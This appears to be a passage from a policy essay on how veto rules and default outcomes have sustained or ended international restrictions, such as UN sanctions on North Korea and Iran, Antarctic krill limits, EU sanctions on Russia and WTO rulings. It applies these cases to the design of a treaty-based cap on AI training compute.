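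Article 25 also has an escape clause, which the United States insisted on. If a review conference adopts a change that does not take effect within three years, any party can give notice that it is withdrawing from the protocol, and the withdrawal takes effect two years later. A state that wanted to mine could therefore avoid another state's veto by leaving, but only if the conference had first adopted a change.

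Nobody has tested these rules, because no state has formally proposed lifting the mining ban. The states with decision-making rights reaffirmed their commitment to it in 2016. Russian ships have surveyed the Antarctic seabed for signs of oil and gas. Russia describes the surveys as scientific research, and no country has started commercial mining.

Weak demand is enough to explain why the ban on Antarctic mining has lasted so far. Thick ice, sea ice and long distances would make Antarctic minerals very expensive, and companies can find the same resources more cheaply elsewhere. The ban may also have helped keep demand weak, since companies have little reason to explore deposits they cannot legally mine for decades. The protocol therefore shows that states will accept a restriction that is very hard to lift if they give up little by doing so at the time.

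A compute cap would come too late to have this advantage. Developers have already passed the cap that Scher and colleagues propose, and many have invested in training larger models. Their governments would face pressure to loosen the cap from its first day.

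## Restrictions that failed or lapsed because keeping them needed agreement

The UN's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so Russia cannot end them with its veto. The experts who monitored the sanctions needed a new mandate every year. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024, and the sanctions continued without the monitors. The veto holders and the target were the same in both cases, which makes this an unusually clean comparison between a measure that continues by default and one that expires by default.

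### North Korea

The Security Council imposed its first sanctions on North Korea in 2006 and last tightened them in December 2017. Since then, the permanent members have disagreed about whether to tighten or ease them. In October 2021, China and Russia circulated a draft resolution that would have eased the sanctions, but the Council never adopted it.

In May 2022, the United States proposed tighter sanctions on North Korea. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Yesterday's Vote on a Sanctions Resolution* (2022), the first American draft would have halved the amount of oil that states may supply to the country. Some members objected that North Korea already received less than it needed, and the final draft would have cut the amount by 25%. It would also have extended the ban on ballistic missile tests to cruise missiles and imposed sanctions on the Lazarus Group, a hacking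 organisation linked to North Korean intelligence. On 26 May, thirteen members voted for the draft, and China and Russia vetoed it.

The United States argued that the Council had already committed itself in 2017 to further measures if North Korea launched another intercontinental missile. It counted six such launches since the start of 2022, according to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9048th meeting* (2022). China replied that the members should decide through consultations what kind of action to take.

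The 2017 promise therefore didn't change the default, because keeping it required another vote. If the Council had instead agreed that any new launch would automatically trigger an oil cut, China and Russia would have needed nine votes and American consent to stop it. They might not have accepted such a clause.

The panel of experts dated from 2009 and had eight members, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. During the 2024 renewal talks, Russia asked for an annual sunset clause on the sanctions themselves. According to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024), the United States instead offered a compromise in which the panel's midterm report would become confidential, the sanctions committee would report less often, and the Council would note that it was prepared to review the sanctions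 by April 2025. Russia vetoed the draft renewal on 28 March.

| Proposal | Vote | What applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ease the sanctions (China and Russia, 2021) | None | The existing sanctions |
| Tighten the sanctions (United States, May 2022) | 13 for, 2 against | The existing sanctions |
| Renew the expert panel for a year (United States, March 2024) | 13 for, 1 against, 1 abstention | No panel after April 2024 |

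Russia was using its veto over the panel's renewal to seek an annual sunset clause for the sanctions, which would have let it end them alone a year later. The other members had to choose between losing the monitors and accepting a clause that put the sanctions at risk, and most opposed the clause. Their choice fits Dziuda and Loeper's model, in which players give up something useful today to protect a default.

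Russia had other reasons for the veto. It argued that the sanctions were outdated and hurt ordinary North Koreans. According to Ungar in *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, a 2024 analysis for the International Crisis Group, Russia was also partly trying to avoid criticism for using North Korean weapons in Ukraine. A monitoring body is especially vulnerable when its renewal needs the agreement of a state it monitors.

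### Sanctions that nobody monitors for the UN

Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up a replacement outside the UN in October 2024. Its September 2026 report covers North Koreans working abroad, whose government confiscates most of their wages. UN sanctions required every country to send these workers home by 2019. The eleven governments estimate that 35,600 to 101,280 were still abroad, nearly all in China and Russia, and that they earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025. These figures come from a statement reprinted in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026).

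North Korea was evading the sanctions long before the panel ended, so the veto did not cause all of the evasion. But the replacement's evidence is less persuasive to the states that most need convincing. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026) draws on public sources and on information from the eleven governments, which do not include China or Russia. The team did notify 35 countries before publication, giving most of those it named a chance to respond. The eleven governments still want the Council to restore the old panel.

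In September 2026, Russia and China ended the monitoring of another set of UN sanctions, those on Iran, by vetoing a one-year extension of the expert panel's mandate. The sanctions and the panel had returned a year earlier through snapback, and the mandate was due to end on 26 September. Eleven Security Council members voted for the extension and two abstained (Lederer, 2026, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*). The sanctions remained in effect.

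A restrictive default gives little protection if a major power denies that the restriction exists. Most of the Security Council thinks the UN sanctions on Iran remain in force, and Britain told the General Assembly that they still bind every UN member (*UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force*, 2026). Russia holds that the Council finished with the issue in October 2025 and had no legal basis even for meeting about it (Anadolu Agency, *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*).

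Veto holders can also obstruct enforcement by withholding consent to appointments. Elected members of the Council normally lead its sanctions committees, but all five permanent members must agree on who leads which. By August 2026, they had failed to agree for eight months because of the dispute over Iran, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (2026). Members can also block individual experts, and Ungar cites press reports that Russia was holding up nominees to four panels at once in 2021.

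An AI agency could lose its inspectors in the same way. Suppose its compute cap has no end date, but State A must consent each year to the inspectors' mandate or budget. State A cannot raise the cap alone, but by withholding consent it can stop the inspectors from checking whether its companies obey the cap. If the founders want the cap to last, they would need to have the inspectors' mandate and budget also continue until the members agree to change them.

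### Antarctic krill

Krill are small crustaceans that whales, seals and penguins eat, and that companies catch for fish feed and omega-3 supplements. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR) manages the fishery by consensus, so each of its 27 members holds a veto. Until 2024, two rules limited the catch in the main fishing grounds, in the south-west Atlantic. One capped the total catch at 620,000 tonnes a year and had no end date. The other, Conservation Measure 51-07, spread that catch between areas and had to be renewed.

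Both rules address a concern from the early 1990s, when, according to CCAMLR, its members recognised that ships might crowd into a few places and harm the local ecosystem. They agreed that they would need limits for smaller areas if the catch passed 620,000 tonnes. In 2009, they adopted Measure 51-07, which capped the catch around the Antarctic Peninsula at a quarter of that amount, or 155,000 tonnes. They regarded the measure as temporary and renewed it several times while they worked on a better one. In 2024, they agreed on neither a replacement nor a renewal, and the measure expired.

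The fleet caught about 500,000 tonnes in the 2023–24 season, the last with area limits. In 2025 the catch reached 620,000 tonnes for the first time, and the fishery closed in August instead of December, according to PBS's *Antarctica's krill fishery shut down after record catch triggers early closure*. More than 57% of the catch came from one area around the Antarctic Peninsula, according to NF-POGO Alumni's *Who Governs the Antarctic Ocean?*. That is over 350,000 tonnes, more than twice what Measure 51-07 would have allowed there.

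The fleet reached the total again in 2026, and the fishery closed early for a second year. *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second year running*, by the whale conservation charity ORCA, gives a catch of only 341,000 tonnes two years earlier, which would make the increase over 80% instead of about a quarter. On either figure, the expiry does not explain the whole increase. According to CCAMLR, catches had been rising since 2010, mainly because of Norway. The concentration of catches around the peninsula is better evidence of the lapse's effect, since the old rule would have prevented it.

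At the 2025 meeting, Norway proposed raising the permanent limit to nearly 1.2 million tonnes, and the European Union and others proposed new area limits to replace Measure 51-07, which had expired. Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025) reports that both proposals failed. Because each needed consensus, the permanent limit stayed in force and the expired area limits were not replaced.

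Whether the lapse was harmful depends on the weight given to local effects. The total limit is about 11% of the catch that CCAMLR considers precautionary for the region, and less than 1% of the estimated 63 million tonnes of krill there, according to The Fish Site. Supporters of a larger fishery can argue that krill as a whole are in little danger. But penguins that feed their chicks near one colony cannot use krill hundreds of kilometres away.

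If the bargaining model is right, a bad default should make agreement easier. The fishing companies lose up to four months of work when the fishery closes early, and crowded fishing worries the conservation-minded governments, so both sides might gain from a deal that combines a higher total with area limits. But the companies can still catch their 620,000 tonnes in the richest waters, which may be good enough for their governments to wait. Members did not agree on a replacement at their 2025 meeting, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year*. They were due to consider a new management system and a protected area around the peninsula in October 2026.

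### European sanctions on Russia

The European Union's economic sanctions on Russia end every 31 January and 31 July unless all 27 member states renew them. Its separate asset freezes on listed people and organisations need renewal every March and September. Each member can therefore threaten to end part of the sanctions four times a year.

The member states have never let the economic sanctions lapse, and renewed them 22 times between June 2015 and December 2025. Hungary, the member most critical of the sanctions, used some of the renewal deadlines to ask for concessions.

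| Deadline | What Hungary wanted | What it got |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022, the list | The removal of three Russian businessmen | Nothing |
| January 2025, economic sanctions | Guarantees for its energy supply | A European Commission statement on energy security, and a promise of further talks with Ukraine on gas |
| March 2025, the list | The removal of several people | The removal of four people |

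These gains are modest because the list had more than 2,400 names, although the four people included the billionaire Viatcheslav Moshe Kantor and Russia's sports minister. Hungary relied on European funds and on trade with the other members, so it had much to lose by carrying out its threat. Slapin's condition applies here: a veto protects a state best when the others have no credible way to retaliate.

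Hungary won its most valuable concession when the EU was adopting a new restriction. In 2022, it held up an embargo on Russian oil until the other members exempted pipeline oil, on which Hungary depended. It also kept the head of the Russian Orthodox Church off the sanctions list. Removing the end dates would therefore take away only part of a reluctant state's leverage, because it could still demand concessions for each new sanction as long as adopting one requires unanimity.

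The risk was greater for the Russian central bank's assets. About €210 billion of them were in the EU, most of them at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. If one member had vetoed a renewal, Russia could have demanded the money back. The EU would have lost leverage it could hardly recover, and a proposed loan to Ukraine against these assets would have become much riskier.

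On 12 December 2025, the member states changed the default by adopting a separate ban on returning the assets. They used Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows emergency economic measures by qualified majority. A qualified majority is 55% of the member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Only Hungary and Slovakia voted against.

| | Before December 2025 | After December 2025 |
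|---|---|---|
| If the members cannot agree | The freeze ends within six months | The freeze continues |
| To keep the assets frozen | Every member must consent | No vote is necessary |
| To release the assets | One member can veto the renewal | A qualified majority must vote to end the ban |

No single member can now release the money, but a large enough majority can do so over a member's objection, unlike under the reverse veto that prolonged the Iraq sanctions. The ban is supposed to last until Russia has stopped its war and paid for the damage, and no longer threatens the European economy in this way.

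Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, called the decision unlawful. His complaint has some force, because the EU treaties require unanimity for foreign policy, and the majority used a clause about economic emergencies to achieve a foreign policy goal. A state that joins an organisation on the understanding that it has a veto may trust that veto less after seeing others get around one. Supporters of the decision could reply that suddenly returning €210 billion to a hostile state would itself be an economic emergency.

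A week after the members protected the freeze, their leaders still could not agree on the loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen assets. They decided instead to borrow €90 billion jointly, and excused Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic from the cost.

Trade restrictions and the list of names still need unanimous renewal. According to Reddy (2026), in *EU sanctions North Korean, Russian targets for supporting DPRK weapons programs*, the EU added 1,569 people and organisations, mostly from Russia's military industry, in October 2026, its largest package so far. The package required unanimity, so no member state vetoed it. The sanctions had grown over more than a decade of short renewal deadlines instead of lapsing.

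### How often restrictions lapse

Failures attract more attention than routine renewals, so the North Korea and krill cases may not be typical. The UN's sanctions regimes, each a set of measures that the Security Council imposed on a country or group, provide a larger sample. By the UN's count, the Council created 31 of them between 1966 and 2024. According to Ungar, 14 were still active in 2024, so 17 had ended.

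Most of the seventeen sanctions regimes ended because the UN Security Council agreed that they had served their purpose, for example after apartheid ended in South Africa and after the wars in Sierra Leone and Liberia. The sanctions on Mali, a travel ban and asset freezes imposed in 2017, ended because of a veto. They needed annual renewal, and in August 2023 Russia vetoed it, although thirteen members voted in favor and China abstained.

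Russia pointed out that Mali's government had asked for the sanctions to end. Western diplomats suspected another motive, since the expert panel on Mali had linked Russian mercenaries to sexual violence. The African members of the Council had declined to support Mali's request. Russia probably wanted to end the North Korean sanctions too, but they had no end date, so it could veto only the renewal of their expert panel.

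Ungar calls the Russian vetoes on Mali and North Korea unusual. Members who dislike a sanctions regime more often abstain, which registers a complaint without blocking renewal. But enough abstentions can end a regime, because a renewal needs nine votes. In May 2024, the renewals of the Libya sanctions and the South Sudan arms embargo each passed with exactly nine. Ungar expected Pakistan's arrival on the Council to endanger such renewals the following year. The South Sudan embargo was renewed in May 2025, again with nine votes, and would have lapsed without a veto if one supporter had abstained.

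Disagreement has had a larger effect on new restrictions. The Council created two regimes during the whole Cold War, eleven in the 1990s, when the permanent members got on fairly well, and four in the decade before 2024. Vetoes of all kinds have also become more common. Security Council Report counted 47 between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years.

The decline in new sanctions regimes has causes besides vetoes. African members have become more sceptical of sanctions on their continent, and the suffering in Iraq damaged the reputation of sanctions everywhere. Still, judging by the numbers, a permissive default seems mainly to prevent new restrictions when great powers quarrel. Existing restrictions usually survive their renewal votes, even where a single permanent member could end them.

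One reason may be that ending a restriction is more conspicuous than failing to create one. A state that vetoes a renewal has to explain why the rule it supported last year is no longer necessary. The right to propose may also matter. Britain, France and the United States draft the resolutions for twelve of the fourteen regimes, so they can adjust a text until it has just enough support.

### What forced review achieves

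Renewal dates have sometimes led to better rules. In 2024, the Council lifted its arms embargo on the Central African Republic's government and applied it to armed groups instead. It made a similar change in Somalia in 2023, after reports that the government had met some of the Council's targets. Five of the fourteen sanctions regimes now include such targets, known as benchmarks, which a government must meet to have the sanctions eased.

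By contrast, the measures against North Korea have barely changed since 2017. A regular deadline gives members who want a looser rule bargaining power and makes the others explain why the rule is still needed. Without one, supporters of the restriction can refuse to discuss it, as the United States could over Iraq.

The Council can also loosen a harsh rule without a deadline when its members agree. In 2022, it exempted humanitarian aid from the asset freezes in all its sanctions regimes, including those with no end date. A deadline matters most when members disagree, and it then also gives leverage to those whose demands have little to do with the rule.

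In 2023, the sanctions on Al-Shabaab, an armed group in Somalia, were due for renewal. Russia privately threatened a veto unless Britain deleted a short reference to Eritrea that had appeared in the resolution every year since 2009. Eritrea had begun voting with Russia on Ukraine at the UN. The demand had nothing to do with whether Al-Shabaab was dangerous. Hungary's requests to take individual Russians off the EU's sanctions list were more closely related to the sanctions themselves, but they too were favours for particular people and were not based on whether the sanctions worked.

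The risk of a lapse also grows with each renewal vote. If each vote has a 2% chance of failing, a restriction renewed every six months has a 67% chance of surviving the 20 votes it faces over ten years. A restriction renewed every two years faces only five votes and has a 90% chance. The EU's 22 successful renewals are reassuring, but they are too few to establish that the risk is small. Even if each renewal had a 10% chance of failing, the chance of all 22 succeeding would be about one in ten.

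This calculation treats each vote as independent and equally risky, which real votes are not. It also ignores that a longer term can make the first vote harder to win. A state that fears being bound may accept a restriction for six months but refuse it for two years, as State B might in the earlier example of a temporary ban. Founders therefore have to weigh the chance of agreement now against protection later.

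The harm from a lapse depends on what can happen before the members restore the rule. The krill fleet has overfished one area for two seasons, and most of that damage may be reversible. If the €210 billion had gone back to Russia, the EU could not easily have recovered it. If a compute cap lapsed for six months, companies could finish several large training runs, and the models would still exist after the members restored the cap.

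The EU reduced a single state's leverage by letting a large majority decide. An agency can combine that with regular review, for instance by requiring a vote every two years but letting most members renew the rule over one state's objection. This works when 25 states want to keep a restriction and two do not. But if the United States and China each hold a veto over a compute cap, no majority can overrule either of them.

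## Snapback and other rules that reverse what a veto does

An agency can change what vetoes block, without removing any of them, by changing the question that members vote on. A veto keeps an activity legal when members are voting on whether to restore a restriction, but it brings the restriction back when they are voting on whether to keep it lifted. Three international bodies have used procedures of this kind.

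| Procedure | What starts it | What needs agreement | If there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions on Iran, 2015–2025 | A complaint by one party to the nuclear deal | Keeping the sanctions lifted | The sanctions return |
| Trade disputes, since 1995 | A ruling against a state | Rejecting the ruling | The ruling takes effect |
| Deep-sea mining, since 1994 | An expert commission's recommendation | Rejecting the mining plan | The plan is approved |

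### Thirty days to keep sanctions lifted

Between 2006 and 2010, the UN Security Council passed six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, most of which imposed or extended sanctions. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit the programme in return for sanctions relief. The other parties to the deal were China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Some of them worried that Russia or China would veto new sanctions if Iran cheated.

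The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) answers this worry in paragraphs 11 and 12, with a procedure known as snapback:

1. A state that is party to the deal notifies the Council that it believes another party has seriously failed to keep its commitments. This starts a 30-day clock.
2. The Council must vote within the 30 days on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has submitted one after ten days, the Council's president must do so.
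3. If the resolution passes, the sanctions stay lifted. If it fails, the six old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

The complaining state could stop the countdown by reporting that the problem was solved. Otherwise, keeping the sanctions lifted required a resolution with nine votes and no veto, so the United States, Britain or France could bring them back alone by vetoing it. Russia and China kept their vetoes but could not use them to block the sanctions, which would return without a new resolution.

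Snapback could be used only until 18 October 2025, when Resolution 2231 was due to expire. If no state had used it by then, the old sanctions would end permanently.

Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls such a clause a trigger termination, because it lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. Each one specifies who can use it, what standard they must apply and how long the change takes. The Council had occasionally given this power to the UN Secretary-General. In 1995, for example, it decided that an arms embargo would end in stages after he reported that Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia had signed a peace agreement. Resolution 2231 appears to be the first to give the power to individual states.

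Caron proposed to remedy the "reverse veto" by letting a large majority of the Council end a measure. Resolution 2231 instead gave each state in the deal the power to end the sanctions relief. Galbraith points out that this concentrates power in a few states, whereas Caron wanted to spread it.

According to Galbraith, the main benefit of a trigger is that a hesitant state can agree to something without fear of being stuck with it. A sunset clause offers similar reassurance, but it takes effect on a fixed date regardless of what has happened. A state with a trigger can act whenever it sees a problem, and can use the threat of acting to influence how others carry out the agreement.

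### The votes of September 2025

France told the Security Council that Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. But France, Germany and the United Kingdom did not trigger snapback until 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the procedure expired. They reported that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the agreed limit, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the “Snapback” of UN Sanctions* (2025). They had offered to extend the deal if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its most enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

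South Korea, which held the Council's presidency, introduced the required resolution on 8 September, and the Council voted on it on 19 September. A week later, it voted on a second resolution, which Russia and China had been circulating since August.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 September | Keep the sanctions lifted | 4 | 9 | 2 |
| 26 September | Extend the deal and the relief by six months | 4 | 9 | 2 |

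Both proposals failed because they received only four of the nine votes they needed, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia. Three permanent members voted against them, but those votes did not count as vetoes because the proposals would have failed anyway. Security Council Report lists four vetoes in 2025, none of them on Iran.

The default still decided the outcome. In an ordinary vote, the nine members that opposed further relief would have been just enough to pass a resolution imposing sanctions, if all nine had supported one. But Russia and China would presumably have vetoed it, and Iran would have stayed free of UN sanctions.

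### Restored sanctions that Russia and China reject

China, Iran and Russia had already declared the European complaint void. They argued that the three governments had lost the right to complain by keeping some of their own sanctions on Iran, by siding with the United States after it left the deal in 2018, and by skipping steps in the deal's dispute procedure. After the second vote, Russia told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia and China held that the relief continued until 18 October and the matter then closed permanently.

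Ten years earlier, Galbraith had pointed out that the complaining state needs only to "believe" that another party has broken the deal, which is a loose standard for a power that one state can use alone. Galbraith argued that the belief must at least be sincere, and that if it clearly were not, other states could treat the trigger as invalid and refuse to restore the sanctions. Russia and China reached the same conclusion, mostly on other grounds.

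In August 2020, the United States tried to use snapback two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain, France and Germany, held that it was no longer a party and so could not file the complaint that triggers snapback. The United States declared the sanctions restored, and almost everyone ignored the declaration. Resolution 2231 did not specify who decides whether a complaint is valid.

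In 2025, far more governments accepted the result. The European Union restored its own matching sanctions on 29 September. UN staff also treat the UN sanctions as back in force and have republished the list of targets, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*.

The Council's committee for these sanctions barely functioned. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026) describes a draft report on the committee's first six months. The committee held no meetings in that time, but it received nine requests to exempt frozen assets, which suggests that some governments were applying the freeze. It did not object to any of the requests, and each time China and Russia wrote that they did not recognise the committee. The draft report needed consensus, so the two countries could also block it.

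The Council could still discuss the subject, because vetoes do not apply to votes on its agenda. In March and June 2026, it voted eleven to two to hold meetings on the sanctions, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. In June, Liberia proposed having UN staff report on Iran while the committee was stuck. But in September the committee still had no chair, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

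The expert panel that Russia and China ended with their veto that month had no members and had never started work. The Council had to appoint its members by consensus and had failed to do so for a year (Nichols, 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*). The committee survived because it has no fixed term (The Citizen, *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*). By October, the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

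VOA reports that the United States has also accused Russia of breaking the restored sanctions by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. Russia's view is that the sanctions were not in force. Snapback bypassed the Russian and Chinese vetoes, but it gave neither country a reason to stop trading with Iran.

### Trade rulings and missing judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) reversed a default for a different purpose, to stop states from blocking rulings against themselves. Under the previous trade system, a panel of experts ruled on each dispute, but the ruling took effect only if all members accepted it, so the losing state could veto it.

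The European Community used that veto twice in a dispute over bananas. It gave better terms to bananas from former European colonies, mostly in Africa and the Caribbean, than to those from Latin America. Panels ruled against it in 1993 and 1994, and it blocked both rulings.

Since 1995, the WTO has used negative consensus to settle disputes. When a member complains, a panel rules, and either side can appeal to a standing court called the Appellate Body. The final ruling takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and no ruling has ever been rejected this way. Each member still has a veto, but can now use it only to keep a ruling in place.

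The United States and four Latin American countries brought the banana dispute to the new system and won. The ruling took effect in September 1997, less than three weeks after the Appellate Body issued it. In 1999, the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against European trade worth $191 million a year. The two sides took another decade to settle the dispute fully, so even a binding ruling worked slowly against a large economy.

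Appointing judges to the Appellate Body required ordinary consensus, not negative consensus. The body had seven judges serving four-year terms, and three heard each case. From 2017, the United States blocked every appointment, complaining that the judges missed deadlines and created obligations that WTO members had never accepted. On 10 December 2019, the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear new cases.

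This gave losing states their old veto back. A panel's ruling cannot take effect during an appeal, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a court that has no judges. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after a panel found that its ban on exporting nickel ore broke trade rules.

The European Union, China and other members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between states that have joined. The United States has not joined. By early 2025, a group of 130 members had proposed more than 80 times to start filling the vacant seats, and the United States had refused each time.

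The successful reform may have contributed to the later breakdown, because a state that could no longer block a ruling it disliked had more reason to block the appointment of the people who would write the next one. Similarly, in the Council's dispute over Iran, Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning but could stop anyone from being appointed to monitor them.

### Approval by default for mining

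The International Seabed Authority uses a reversed vote to make permission harder to block. A company that wants to explore or mine the international seabed needs a sponsoring state and an approved plan of work. The authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts whom the member states nominate and elect, reviews the plan first. If the commission recommends approval, the plan goes to the 36-member council.

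The council can reject a recommended plan only by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority in each of four groups of states. Three of the groups have four members each: large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, and large exporters. If two of the four investors vote against rejection, their group lacks a majority and the plan passes, even if the other 34 council members vote to reject it. The plan also passes if the council does not act within 60 days, unless it has set a longer deadline.

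This rule dates from a 1994 agreement that aimed to bring in industrial countries, which had feared that their companies would be kept out by a majority of developing countries. The original 1982 treaty made it even harder to reject a recommended plan, because rejection required consensus. But the treaty excluded the applicant's sponsoring state from that consensus, so the sponsor could not block the rejection of its own company's plan.

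The reversal applies only if the commission of experts has recommended a plan. If the commission advises against the plan or makes no recommendation, approval needs a two-thirds majority, and a majority against the plan in any one group can block it. Much of the power therefore lies with the commission, which can decide by simple majority. The authority has issued about thirty exploration contracts under these rules. By 2025 it had approved no commercial mining, so nobody has tested the rule on a plan that many states strongly opposed.

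Resolution 2231 contained a similar rule for nuclear trade with Iran. A commission of the deal's parties reviewed proposed sales, and its recommendations took effect unless the Council voted to reject them within five working days. One permanent member could therefore let a recommended sale through by vetoing the rejection. A single veto could protect a sale or bring back the sanctions, depending on what the Council was voting on.

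An AI agency could copy the mining rule for individual training runs. Suppose its technical staff review each run first. A run they reject does not go ahead, and a run they recommend goes ahead unless both State A and State B vote to forbid it. As in the earlier example, 50 of 1,000 runs are dangerous. The staff and each state independently misjudge 20% of runs.

| | Restrictive default | Staff review, then permissive default | Permissive default |
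|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous runs permitted, out of 50 | 2 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Safe runs blocked, out of 950 | 342 | 220 | 38 |

Compared with the restrictive default, the staff review permits 1.6 more dangerous runs and blocks about 122 fewer safe ones. It is better unless wrongly permitting a run does more than 76 times as much harm as wrongly prohibiting one. Like the mining rule, it also stops one state from blocking every run by a rival's companies. But these results depend on the staff being independent. If State A chose them and they approved everything, the rule would become an ordinary permissive default.

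### Choosing the trigger

Snapback would suit an agency that wanted to loosen a cap cautiously. Suppose State A and State B have a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP and agree to try 10²⁶. They add a clause saying that if either state complains, the old cap returns after 30 days unless both vote to keep the new one. State A can then agree to the trial knowing that it can end it without State B's consent.

In the earlier two-year example, State A refused to lift a ban because State B would have vetoed restoring it in a dangerous year. If State A could restore the ban by complaining, it would do so only in a dangerous year. State A could then expect a total of 1.5 from lifting the ban, and State B could expect 4.5. A permission that expires after a year gives the same totals, but with this rule the states would not need to renew the permission in a calm year, and State A could restore the ban partway through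 a year.

A trigger copied from Resolution 2231 would respond only to broken commitments. Large training runs could turn out to be dangerous even if every company obeys the rules, so the trigger would also have to cover new evidence of danger. That would make it easier to abuse, because State A could complain whenever a company in State B was about to overtake one of its own.

Galbraith suggests balancing the parts of the clause against one another. A neutral official might have wide discretion and a short waiting period, while states might have to meet a specific standard, act in pairs and wait longer. In an agency where only two states hold vetoes, requiring both to complain would make the clause pointless, since they could vote for the old cap instead. It might work better to let one state complain and have an independent panel confirm the evidence.

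The sanctions on Iran fell mainly on Iran, but a restored compute cap would also bind companies in the state that complained. That would discourage some abusive complaints, but it could also discourage justified ones. The Europeans waited six years after Iran began exceeding its limits before they triggered snapback, even though the sanctions cost them relatively little, and they probably acted then because the trigger was about to expire. An AI agency might do better to give its trigger no end date, so that a state does not have to choose between using it early and losing it.

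### The deadline and the rule to return to

A 30-day warning is long enough for a company to finish a large training run. About 39,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second with no efficiency losses, could complete 10²⁶ operations in that time. Galbraith warns that a state authorised to use military force might similarly fight harder in its remaining time if it learns that its authorisation will end in sixty days. An AI agency could avoid this problem by suspending runs above the old cap as soon as a state complains, then using the 30 days to decide whether they can resume. False complaints would then do more harm, which is another reason to have someone check the evidence quickly.

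Snapback also needs an earlier restriction. In Iran's case, the Council already had six complete resolutions to restore. An agency that began with no cap would have nothing to restore, unless its founders wrote a cap into the agreement and suspended it from the start.

The earlier rule may be out of date when it returns. After the 2026 veto, the United States said it would start updating the list of people and companies under sanctions, according to Anadolu Agency. A compute cap would go out of date faster, because algorithms keep improving. The founders could reduce this problem by having the agency's staff adjust the suspended cap every year by a fixed formula.

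The clause would also have to deal with what companies did while the looser rule applied. Resolution 2231 protected firms from retroactive penalties for business that was legal under the deal. A similar promise to AI companies would be fair to those that followed the rules, but it would leave any dangerous models they had trained in use. The agency would need a separate rule on whether companies could keep running them.

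### States that would have to apply it

The Iran case suggests two additions that would make a restored cap harder to deny. One is a named official or court that rules within days on whether a complaint is valid, and whose ruling stands unless both veto holders reject it. The other is a rule that inspectors stay in their posts until successors arrive, because even a mandate with no end date is of little use if the posts are empty. If the states could not agree on a successor, the agency could choose one from a list they approved at the start.

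Even a well-drafted clause works only if governments act on it. Most governments could apply the Iran sanctions without Russian or Chinese help, but Iran still had those two powerful trading partners. If State B refused to recognise a restored compute cap, the other members could stop selling it chips, but its companies could continue training if they already had enough. State A would then have to decide whether to hold its own companies to a cap that its main rival was ignoring.

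## Vetoes and defaults in draft AI treaties

Two draft treaties from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set voting rules for an AI agency and specify what would apply if a vote failed. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published online, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft would create an agency with a 15-member council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members elected for two-year terms. Each member would have one vote, and none would have a veto.

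The November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues keeps much of the same text but gives the council only two members, the United States and China, which decide by consensus. Other states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues argue that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical reality, and that the agreement will be easier to adapt if few parties have to consent. Consensus between two members is more flexible than unanimity among all the members, but majority voting would be more flexible still.

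Both drafts cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and limit further training of older models to 10²³ FLOP. Governments must report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP before they start. Both treaties have unlimited duration, so the cap stays in force unless the members change it.

| Decision | Book's draft | US-China draft | What one veto does in the US-China draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the cap | A council majority, or the cap stays | Both states, or the cap stays | Keeps the restriction |
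| Lower the cap | A council majority, or the cap stays | Both states, or the cap stays | Blocks a tighter restriction |
| Emergency change to the cap | The director acts at once, and the change lapses after 30 days unless a majority approves it | The director acts at once, and the change lapses after 30 days unless both states approve it | Ends an emergency tightening |
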